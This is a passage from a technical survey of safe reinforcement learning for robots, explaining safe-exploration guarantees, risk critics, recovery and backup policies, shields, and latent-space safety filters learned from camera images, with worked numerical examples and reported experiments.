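where m is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. Suppose δ is 0.05, B is 2 and φ(ζ) is 3. Two state variables then require about 66,000 samples, and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that this worst-case number can be large, and report that far fewer samples produced safe policies in practice. With far fewer samples, however, the theorem no longer supplies the guarantee.

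They also change how the agent explores. Among the safe policies that pass through at least a minimum amount of uncertainty, the agent chooses the one with the highest reward. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this minimum, the agent follows it. If no safe policy does, nothing worth exploring is left and training stops. On the simulated pendulum, this method reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe's separate exploration phase.

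### One long run

Resets are hard to do outside a laboratory, so Prajapat and colleagues let the agent learn in a single uninterrupted run. The agent plans a path that must obey the limits and end in the safe set under every plausible model. The path must also pass through a state where the predictions are still uncertain under at least one plausible model.

The agent can't be sure of reaching that state, because it doesn't fully know the dynamics. But it learns something either way. If it gets there, it takes the measurement it wanted. If it ends up somewhere else, the model must have been wrong along the way, and the agent has recorded where. The argument rests on a limit to how far two paths can drift apart. If the model's error and the noise together are at most e per step, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant L, then after H steps the planned and actual paths differ by at most

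e(1 + L + L² + … + L^{H−1}).

For ten steps this is 10e if L is 1, but 113e if L is 1.5 and 1,023e if L is 2. If the gap is larger, the model must have been off by more than e somewhere. The same sum is also a problem for long plans, and the researchers note that their bound on exploration time grows exponentially with the planning horizon when L is greater than 1.

The agent always keeps a route back to the safe set, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's rover keeps a route home, but after each new measurement it can plan again from where it is instead of taking that route. In simulations of a drone in disturbed air and a racing car, the algorithm's total shortfall against an agent that knew the dynamics was about a tenth of the shortfall of either an algorithm that never collected new data or one that explored first and pursued the task afterwards.

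None of these proofs shows that the agent will find the best safe policy. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. Under every policy in between, the car hits the obstacle, so no series of small, safe changes leads from one route to the other. An agent that starts with the left-hand route may never find the right-hand one, even if it is much better. Prajapat et al. and Vignola et al. therefore compare their agents only with safe policies reachable through a continuous series of safe changes.

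### Bounding the chance of an accident directly

Expected costs are an indirect way to control the chance of an accident. Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit that chance with a barrier function for random dynamics. Their function W runs in the opposite direction to h, with low values at the start and high values in the unsafe set. Suppose W is at most η at the starting state, at least ν at every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. The chance of entering the unsafe set within T steps is then at most

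(η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.01, ν = 1, c = 0.0001 and T = 500, the bound is 6%. If c is 0.001, it is 51%, so a small error in c can ruin the bound over a long run.

Finding c normally requires knowing the dynamics. Majumdar and colleagues estimate the average change in W from recorded steps, giving the most weight to steps that began in similar states with similar actions. This turns the search for W into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The agent keeps improving W as it explores, and a filter replaces actions that would violate the barrier's conditions.

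The method assumes no nominal physics model, but the designer still has to list the unsafe states and choose a kernel. The true transition probabilities must belong to the family of functions that this kernel defines. The learned barrier provably approaches a correct one as data accumulate, so the bound is least trustworthy at the start of training, when the agent most needs protection.

### When neural networks replace Gaussian processes

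Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets and work poorly with many state variables. For complicated robots, researchers usually replace them with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. Where the networks' predictions differ, the data were probably too sparse to determine the right one. But the size of the difference doesn't bound the error the way β_nσ_n does, because all the networks can make the same error. For example, five networks trained only on dry floor might make the same wrong prediction about how the cart will brake on ice.

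Barrier filters have gone through this change. According to Majumdar and colleagues, a method that Cheng and colleagues published in 2019 gives high-probability safety for deterministic dynamics that are partly known. It learned the unknown part with a Gaussian process. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, use an ensemble instead and train it on stored data before the agent starts to explore. The networks learn f and g in control-affine dynamics, and for a state s and an action a the filter requires

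h(s + f(s) + g(s)a − qσ(s)) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) − ε.

Here σ(s) is the average noise level the networks predict, q sets the margin's width, and ε lets the filter relax the condition, at a heavy penalty, when no action satisfies it.

The margin includes the predicted noise but not how far the networks disagree, so it may not widen where data are missing. Subtracting it from every state variable also isn't always cautious. For the cart, subtracting it from the speed raises h, even though subtracting it from the distance to the wall lowers h. The stored data also have to cover enough of the state space and be collected safely. In simulated robot tasks, Narava and colleagues report rewards similar to those of existing methods with significantly fewer violations. This is useful but weaker than the hard guarantee that barrier functions give when the model is right.

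ActSafe also has a version that uses an ensemble, for robots that see through a camera. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an agent safe when its networks start with random weights. They therefore let the agent collect data for the first 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without penalizing unsafe behaviour, as if under supervision in a controlled setting. Afterwards the agent violated its safety limits much less than the methods it was compared with, but the proof for Gaussian processes doesn't apply to this version.

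Vignola and colleagues tested the approach on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second based on the last five sets of measurements, 45 numbers in all. They trained an ensemble on recordings of real drives, then let the car continue learning on the track. The safety cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout. A version that used the ensemble's average prediction had higher safety costs. The experiment supports checking each model separately, although the theorem covers Gaussian processes and not the networks in the car.

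Dyna-SAuR, the method in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), requires less prior knowledge than most methods. It needs a definition of failure and some initial data, but no safe starting policy or physics model. It trains a safety filter entirely inside a learned ensemble model. The filter earns a reward for each step on which the system avoids failure states and the ensemble's uncertainty stays below a threshold. Violating either condition ends the simulated run with a large penalty. The agent then explores the real environment behind this filter, and the new data enlarge the region where the model's uncertainty is low, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

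In a simulated task where a cart had to carry a balanced pole to a distant goal, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten training runs. It failed at least a hundred times less often than the comparison methods, both on this task and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. These counts exclude any failures during the initial data collection.

The walking robot performed well from early on but then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues suggest that the region where the ensemble is certain is hard to enlarge when there are so many variables. They do not prove that the filter is safe in the real environment. It is safe only to the extent that the model is accurate wherever the ensemble is certain, which they could check only by experiment.

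## Recovery policies and learned risk estimates

An agent can learn from past accidents to estimate how likely an action is to lead to one, without using a dynamics model to predict the next state. When the estimated risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes over. This suits robots that see through cameras, because their dynamics and safety limits are hard to write down in terms of pixels.

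### Two policies and a risk score

Many safe learning methods train one policy both to earn reward and to avoid harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these aims conflict during exploration and that combining them can produce a worse policy. Their method, Recovery RL, therefore trains a task policy only to earn reward and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the risk of an accident.

A neural network called the risk critic determines which policy acts. For a state s and an action a, it estimates

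Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if s is already an accident and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. This is a Bellman equation, which defines a value at one step through the value at the next. The factor 1 − c appears because an accident ends the episode, so nothing after it counts. If γ is 1, Q is the probability of an accident at any later time. A smaller γ gives less weight to distant accidents.

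Learning Q requires only recorded steps. For each step, training moves the critic's estimate closer to the right-hand side of the equation. With γ at 0.8, a cart certain to hit the wall at the next step gets a score of 0.8, a cart two steps from a certain crash gets 0.64, and so on.

At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's risk score is at most a threshold ε, the agent carries it out. Otherwise, the agent carries out the recovery policy's action.

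Together, γ and ε limit how early a warning can come. In a test on a physical robot, γ was 0.55 and ε was 0.05. An accident that is certain to happen in five steps then scores 0.55⁵, or just over 0.05, which triggers a warning, but one six steps away scores only 0.028, which doesn't. At ten actions a second, the cart would get only half a second's warning, but it needs two seconds to stop from 10 m/s when braking at 5 m/s². Raising γ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a value spreads high scores so widely that the critic can barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

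When the recovery policy steps in, the agent carries out an action that the task policy didn't choose. Recovery RL trains the task policy as if its own proposal had produced the result. Suppose the task policy proposes full throttle near the wall and the recovery policy brakes. The task policy then learns that proposing full throttle there slows the cart and earns little reward. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. For shields, Koenighofer and colleagues instead recommend crediting the action carried out. Recovery RL does that only for the critic and the recovery policy, which have to learn the real effects of actions.

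### Accidents arranged in advance

An untrained critic gives arbitrary scores, so Thananjeyan and colleagues first train the critic and the recovery policy on records that include accidents. To make these records for the navigation tasks and the physical robot, they started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they guided a gripper towards the blocks and added random noise to its movements when it got close.

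| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1: move a point past obstacles | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2: the same with other obstacles | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen only through images | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lift one block without toppling any | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 |

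The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. It had to use images from an overhead camera to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

The researchers scored each method by

(successes + 1)/(violations + 1),

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulated tasks, and 3 times on the robot. There, they compared it with only two other methods, one of which ignored safety, and ran each method three times. In the first block task, the version of Recovery RL that planned its recoveries with a learned dynamics model had both the most successes and the fewest violations. The version without such a model did much worse on both block tasks.

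An agent can have a high ratio and still have many accidents. One with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, the same as one with 9 successes and no violations. The ratio also leaves out the violations in the table and any that occurred while the researchers tuned the methods to maximize the ratio.

Those earlier violations were useful. Recovery RL performed much worse without pretraining, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance less. In the first block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. At the rate in the table, those steps would contain about 18 violations.

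The remaining accidents had different causes. In the maze and the first block task, between 83% and 98% of them happened after the recovery policy had taken over. The critic had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not avoid the accident. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the agent could call a human supervisor at this point. On the physical robot, however, every violation occurred while the task policy was still in control, so the critic would not have triggered a call to the supervisor.

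### A new hazard with a low score

Suppose the cart's critic has learned from 600 recorded collisions with walls and shelves. It takes as input the cart's speed and the distance measured by a forward-facing rangefinder. The cart approaches the edge of a loading dock, a drop that appears nowhere in the records. The rangefinder's beam passes over the edge and hits a building 30 m away. The records contain 2,000 steps with similar readings, none of them followed by an accident, so the critic's score is close to 0. The recovery policy could stop the cart, but it takes over only when the score exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so the task policy stays in control and drives the cart off the edge.

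Ignoring discounting, one fall raises the critic's average for these readings to only 1 in 2,001, or about 0.0005. Reaching 0.2 would take about 500 falls, and by then the critic would also stop the cart from crossing open floor, where the readings are the same.

A downward-facing camera would let the critic distinguish the edge from open floor, but with no edges in its training data, its score for the edge would depend on how the network happened to extrapolate. A Gaussian process would at least give a wide range of values that far from its measurements, while a critic gives a single number. Recovery RL trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher score, but both are trained on the same records and can have the same error.

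Recovery RL therefore needs examples of every important kind of failure and a signal that marks them, but it doesn't need to be given a dynamics model. On the surgical robot, the failure signal came from a neural network trained to detect collisions. If the network missed a collision, the critic would learn from that step as if it were safe.

### Learning to get back

Another approach is to have the agent practise returning to its starting point, and let it continue with its task only while it expects to be able to return. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to undo it. The reset policy earns reward for reaching states like those in which episodes begin. If that reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, its value Q_reset(s, a) is the estimated probability of getting back after taking action a. When the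 forward policy proposes an action with

Q_reset(s, a) < Q_min,

the agent doesn't take it and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, the agent can go further from the start.

Leave No Trace applies Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that the agent be able to return, but it learns to estimate the chance of return instead of calculating it from a belief about the dynamics. The estimate can be wrong, so the agent may end up somewhere it can't leave. If the reset policy, which tries to bring the agent back to its starting state, fails N times in a row, the agent asks for a hard reset, in which a person puts it back. Repeated failure doesn't prove that return is impossible, because a better policy might have managed it. A larger N avoids some unnecessary hard resets, but a stuck agent wastes more time before it asks for one.

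Eysenbach and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, comparing it with ordinary training, which uses a hard reset after every episode. In one experiment, an arm pushed a puck that it could knock out of reach. The arm earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many hard resets. In another, a two-legged "cheetah" ran along a cliff it could fall off, and it earned more reward with about a tenth as many hard resets.

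These figures don't directly measure safety, because ordinary training uses a hard reset even when nothing has gone wrong. A better test of the early stops is to vary Q_min. In a small grid world, raising it from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78% without lengthening the time needed to solve the task. With the arm, a higher Q_min cut hard resets by 33% with almost no loss of reward.

Eysenbach and colleagues train an ensemble of value functions, usually 20, to make the estimate more reliable. With only one, the arm failed to learn its task and still needed many hard resets. The agent can stop when any member gives a value below Q_min, or only when all of them do. In the grid world, only the agent that required all members to fall below Q_min explored efficiently, and more cautious agents failed to solve the task when Q_min was high. In the continuous tasks, the choice made little difference.

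Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. For example, the cheetah has to fall off the cliff before it can learn to avoid it. They also treat all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. On a real robot, the agent would also have to judge from noisy sensors whether it had returned to its starting state, and it would count a reset as successful if it couldn't detect that a glass had cracked.

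### A shield that checks the way back

Learned recovery comes with no guarantee, because both the risk estimate and the recovery policy may be wrong. Goodall and Belardinelli obtain a guarantee by assuming that a safe backup policy and an invariant set already exist. The invariant set is a region where the backup policy can keep the system indefinitely, despite disturbances and sensor noise. The agent starts inside this set and may leave it if it can return.

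Before each action, the shield uses a Gaussian process model of the dynamics to predict what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for N steps. The model gives a range of likely states at each step. The shield allows the action only if every range lies inside the safe set and the last range also lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

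Suppose the predicted distance between the cart and the wall is 1.5 m at some step, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, the range has to extend about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean, to 0.4 m, so the check passes. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the range extends past the wall and the check fails.

The safety proof works by induction. The agent starts where the backup policy is safe, and it takes a new action only if the backup could recover afterwards. If a later check fails, the agent can still use the recovery path it found at the previous step. Each check may be wrong with probability ε_t, and the chance of any accident is at most the sum of these probabilities. With ε_t at 1 in 10,000, the theorem guarantees at least a 98% chance of completing 200 steps safely, but only 90% for 1,000 steps.

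A second theorem shows that the Gaussian process check is valid when the dynamics are smooth, the model is calibrated, and the predicted states are close enough to Gaussian for their mean and covariance to describe the distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the last condition and found that it broadly held, but in one obstacle task the predictions failed the statistical tests at 13 of 21 time steps. The departures may be small, but small departures matter most in the extreme tails of the distribution, and a guarantee about 1-in-10,000 events depends on those tails.

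The experiments covered ten simulated tasks, each run five times. By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test. In one obstacle task, a standard method that penalizes violations scored 34.2 to the shielded agent's 22.9 but was never safe. That method also started at a disadvantage because it had no backup policy. The shielded agent did commit some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, so the guarantee doesn't cover the period when the agent knows least.

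The hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shielded agent never fell and earned a reward of 1,000, but only because the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The invariant set was so small that the shield classified almost every state as unrecoverable, and the backup policy earned the reward for surviving by keeping the robot upright.

### Spending a safety budget

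SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, limits the expected cost of each episode to a budget d. Its backup is a cautious policy, called the policy prior, that can already do the task to some extent. At step t, the agent may follow its new policy only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d,

where Q_c is a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior.

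Suppose the budget is 10 and there is no discounting. The cart has incurred a cost of 4, the model predicts 3 more under the prior, and the allowance for uncertainty is 2. The total is 9, so the new policy can act. If the cart then scrapes a shelf at a cost of 2, the total rises to 11 and the prior takes over.

To calculate Q_c, SOOPER simulates the prior in the best-estimate model and adds λ times the model's uncertainty to the cost of every step. The proof needs

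λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √m) · β/σ,

where C depends on the maximum cost, m is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the model's error bounds and σ is the size of the noise. This can be enormous. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, m = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.0001 per step would then add about 59 to the predicted cost of a long run, and with a budget of 10 the prior would never give up control. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues varied λ and found that lower values gave better performance, while higher values made the agent keep to its limit more reliably.

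The agent also learns when to rely on the prior policy. It trains its new policy in the learned model, where a run ends whenever the prior would have taken over. The final reward is a cautious estimate of what the prior would have collected from there, so training favors avoiding a takeover when the new policy can collect more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The regret bound covers performance during learning, whereas the proof for ActSafe covers only the final policy. Both results limit averages, so the cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget.

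In five simulated tasks, the prior was trained under one set of dynamics and SOOPER continued training under another. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training in all five, and performed at least as well as any other method that stayed within the limit. It was then tested on a remote-controlled car that had to get past three tyres, using a prior from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car's average reward roughly doubled while its cost stayed within the limit. SOOPER also worked with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. As with ActSafe's camera version, the tests used ensembles of neural networks, which the theorems don't cover.

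### Where the backup comes from

The simplest backup is an emergency manoeuvre written by hand. In Goodall and Belardinelli's obstacle tasks, the backup stops the agent, which works because standing still on clear ground is always safe. But the agent may learn little from such a backup. Wendl and colleagues gave a simulated robot a navigation task made harder by a smaller goal. With a braking backup, the robot stayed within its limit but learned more slowly than with a prior trained on the easier version.

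Braking wouldn't help a robot balancing on one leg. For the pole-balancing and Hopper tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the backup from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so building it required knowledge that the learning agent didn't have. For Hopper, they also checked the invariant set with 256 simulated runs per candidate. Even if none of these runs fails, the failure rate could plausibly be about 1%, but the theorem assumes that the backup never leaves the set. The researchers list the need for a backup made in advance as a limitation and suggest computing or improving it during learning.

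For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER's priors with varied physical properties but no noise. They then tested the agent with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The agent still met its limits, which they attribute to the priors being conservative enough. Before the first real trial, an operator would have to know how conservative the priors need to be.

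A backup policy can also fail outside the conditions it was designed for. Suppose a cart's backup policy has learned, at speeds up to 5 m/s, to avoid obstacles by swerving along a circle with a radius of 5 m. The sideways acceleration is v²/r, so the swerve needs 5 m/s² at 5 m/s but 20 m/s² at 10 m/s. If the cart tips over at 8 m/s², it can swerve safely at 5 m/s but would overturn at 10 m/s.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield could prevent this by predicting the swerve before it lets the cart speed up. With no data from high speeds, a calibrated model would give wide prediction ranges, so the check would fail and the cart would stay slow. SOOPER's uncertainty penalty has a similar effect, but SOOPER's proof also assumes that the prior's expected cost is low enough from every state, which is false for this backup. Recovery RL has no term for unfamiliar speeds, so its critic might give the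 acceleration a low risk score.

If the cart reaches 10 m/s anyway, perhaps on an unexpected slope, each of these methods switches to a backup policy that will tip it over. The risk grows as the agent improves, because a better task policy may drive the cart faster and further than anything in the data used to build the backup. The operator therefore has to keep testing the backup from the states the new policy reaches, and any failed test on the real machine is an accident.

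## Safety filters built on world models learned from images

If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets up by its closed end, a spill can become certain before any sweets leave the bag, even if the arm then slows down or turns the bag. A backup policy has to take over before that point, and choosing when requires predicting how the bag and its contents will move. For the cart, the stopping distance v²/(2b) was enough to make that choice. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, argue that for a gripper, a soft bag and loose sweets, it would be extremely difficult to write down either the dynamics or a function that marks the failures, even if the state were known more exactly than cameras allow. The robot has only its joint positions and camera images of about 200,000 numbers each, while the grids used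 for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability already fail at a dozen variables.

A spill is easy to recognize in a picture, though. Nakamura and colleagues use this in their latent safety filter, where "latent" means a compressed code for the current situation.

### Reachability on compressed codes

The filter has four parts:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, compresses the camera images into a code z.
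2. A world model predicts the next code z′ from z and the action a. (World models in general predict future observations or codes for them, and some predict text instead of images.)
3. A failure classifier gives each code a score ℓ(z), which is positive for safe situations and negative for failures. It learns from recorded images that carry a safe or unsafe label.
4. A value function V(z) gives the lowest score that the robot will reach from z if it acts as safely as possible.

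The value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

A negative value means that the world model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. The formula resembles the one for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, but it is less cautious because it averages over the predicted next codes instead of assuming the worst disturbance. The codes contain too many numbers for a grid-based solution (544 in the simplest experiment), so reinforcement learning estimates V from runs simulated entirely in the world model. In that experiment, each run starts from the code of a real image and lasts 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the training data.

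The same training produces a safety policy. When the robot proposes an action, the filter predicts the next code and allows the action if V at that code is above a small threshold. Otherwise, the safety policy chooses the action.

Training the filter causes no new accidents. But the world model can predict spills only if its training recordings include them, so 150 of the 1,300 recordings for the bag task showed the robot spilling sweets.

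### The first experiments

Nakamura and colleagues began with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, because this task has an exact solution for comparison. They picked 250 starting states from which a perfect controller would stay safe. The policy that worked from images stayed safe in 240, and a similar policy that received the car's true position stayed safe in 246. The images showed everything that mattered in this task, and learning from them made the policy only slightly less safe.

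Next, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one failed run, the classifier recognized the failure only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The comparison method was a risk critic of the kind used in Recovery RL, trained in the same world model:

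| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 runs, so blocks toppled in four fewer runs with the latent filter than with the first risk critic. The latent filter still failed in a fifth of its runs.

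The test on a real robot arm used a bag of Skittles. One policy had learned from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single Skittle. The filter didn't interfere with a competent policy, which dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

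The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder gave these bags codes similar to those of Skittles bags, while the world model could predict only how a Skittles bag moves. The cart on the ice patch made the same kind of error when it applied measurements from dry floor.

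### Predictions about unfamiliar actions

Gaps in the recordings can make a filter too cautious. When the recorded car had only driven straight or turned left, the filter treated every state that called for a right turn as unsafe. Gaps can also make a filter miss danger. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions rates the drive as safe.

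Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied errors like this in a model trained on hundreds of hours of video from 200 simulated tasks. The errors were concentrated in situations with little training data and took three forms. Sometimes the model redrew what it was shown, so that a new maze kept its ball and goal but got the walls of a familiar maze. Sometimes its prediction hardly depended on the action. And sometimes it predicted impossible events, such as the ball in *Pong* jumping back into play after a point.

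Seo and colleagues respond by treating unfamiliar transitions as failures. Their filter, UNISafe, trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next code, each as a probability distribution. It then calculates

u = (entropy of the combined prediction) − (average entropy of the separate predictions),

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, the situation is noisy but familiar, and u is zero. If they make different predictions, u is large. The classifier's score ℓ(z) becomes

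min{ ℓ(z), c(ε − u) },

with c a positive constant, so any transition with u above the threshold ε counts as a failure.

The check has to cover the transition as well as the code it leads to, because the car's impossible jump ended in a familiar place. In a test where the recordings contained no failures, UNISafe identified 95% of the unsafe states, compared with 56% for a check on codes alone.

Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal prediction on held-out recordings. These recordings cover only familiar situations, since nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. The resulting guarantee therefore limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one, but not how many unfamiliar dangers it misses.

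In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, the unfiltered policy failed 41% of the time, the plain latent filter 30% and UNISafe 20%. UNISafe overrode the policy about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain latent filter, and left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1%.

UNISafe would hinder an agent more if it were still learning because, as with a robust shield, an action that the agent never tries can stay blocked forever. Hansen and Wang's agent instead uses similar warning signals to seek out trajectories where the model seems likely to be wrong, and about 50 such recordings were enough to adapt the model to a new simulated environment. On a real robot, the same rule would favor the transitions that UNISafe forbids.

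### When all the networks agree on the wrong answer

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this can fail over longer predictions. They started two kinds of model from unfamiliar states. A model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds soon became unstable, and its ensemble's disagreement rose. A common type of image-based world model instead drifted back towards familiar codes, where its ensemble agreed again even though the real system was in a different state. Disagreement was still a good guide to the error of a single step, but not to the error accumulated over the whole prediction.

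An ensemble can also miss a change that the images don't show. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery region where a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's uncertainty score barely changed when the car entered the region, and the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal's own filter waits for the next camera image and measures how wrong the last prediction was:

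e = ‖z − ẑ‖,

where ẑ is the predicted code and z is the code inferred from the new image. From recent errors, adaptive conformal inference sets a radius q. The filter then looks for the lowest value of V within a distance q of the next predicted code, up to a fixed maximum distance, and uses that value to decide. On the slippery region, the errors grew, the search widened and the safety policy steered the car away in time.

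They also tested four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded throws, some of which missed the bin. When the tomato was jerked out, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. In a separate simulation with a moving arm, UNISafe often stalled because it classified so many situations as unfamiliar.

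Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius. With the settings they used on the real arm, that limit is at least 45% of steps and holds with 75% probability.

### Showing the filter what to avoid

Each of these filters has a failure classifier that is fixed before the robot starts work. AnySafe, by Agrawal and colleagues, accepts a picture of what to avoid and replaces the classifier's score with a measure of how much the current code differs from the picture's code. During training, any recorded image can serve as the user's picture. A threshold calibrated on pairs of images that count as similar determines how close the robot may come.

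In the car task, AnySafe achieved a balanced accuracy of 94% across 50 different pictures, compared with 97% for a filter trained for a single obstacle. (Balanced accuracy gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.) Comparing the raw codes gave only 76%, because two codes can be similar for reasons unrelated to safety.

The researchers therefore trained an extra network so that the similarity between codes matched a labelled score. For a robot sweeping sweets across a table, they computed this score from the objects' positions in the image. This reintroduces a hand-written measure of danger, which works better for objects on a table than for a spill. The method also works only for images like those in the world model's training data.

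### Hazards that the camera doesn't show

An image can't specify a hazard that isn't visible in it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) gave a robot the task of holding a pan of wax over a hotplate and lifting it before the wax passed 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

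A simple classifier that used the ordinary camera's codes labelled 87% of test images correctly, but its balanced accuracy was 63%, so overall accuracy overstated how well the camera worked.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. The robot had apparently learned that lifting prevents overheating, but the ordinary images held little information about how hot the wax was, so it lifted the pan at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary.

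In a second task, the camera could show a failure but not the signs that one was coming. The robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to calibrate how much predicted risk the filter should accept. The threshold was 2% for the camera-only filter and 24% for a filter that also used a touch sensor. Both then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle, close to the 12% target. But calibration had made the camera-only filter safer mainly by making it refuse most pours, including harmless ones. With an empty bottle, it allowed pouring in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

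### Hazards that the code leaves out

The encoder can also discard information that is present in the image. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, prove that this can make every possible check on the codes fail. Suppose the cart's code includes its position but omits the temperature of its battery, which catches fire at 50 degrees above normal. One cart's battery starts at the normal temperature and stays there. Another's starts half a degree too warm, and the excess doubles every minute, so it catches fire in under seven minutes. If the two carts move identically, their codes are identical throughout. The world model can predict every code perfectly, so Cao and Bansal's error measure stays at zero. Any monitor that uses only codes and actions must produce the same result for both carts.

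A guarantee is still possible if the hidden quantity settles down by itself. If the excess halved every minute and never started above 5 degrees, a fixed safety margin would cover it. In general, a barrier function computed on codes keeps the true safety level h at or above

−(Lγ/κ + D),

provided that it doesn't overstate the safety of a chosen reference state for each code. Here γ is the largest error in the predicted motion of the codes, L is how steeply the barrier function changes, and κ is the rate in the barrier condition. D is the most that safety can fall below the reference state among states that share a code. A better world model reduces γ but leaves D as it was.

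Calculating D requires the true state, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) replace D with the overlap, which they calculate from labelled recordings. They group recorded transitions with similar codes and actions into cells. Suppose a cell contains 90 safe transitions and one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing the 90 safe transitions too. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that lie in cells that also contain a hazard. It is therefore the smallest share that such a filter can refuse while still refusing every recorded hazard.

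In their experiment, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block stood at a random place, visible in the camera images but absent from the ball's own position and speed readings. An action was a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards. The researchers compared three designs, each calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards:

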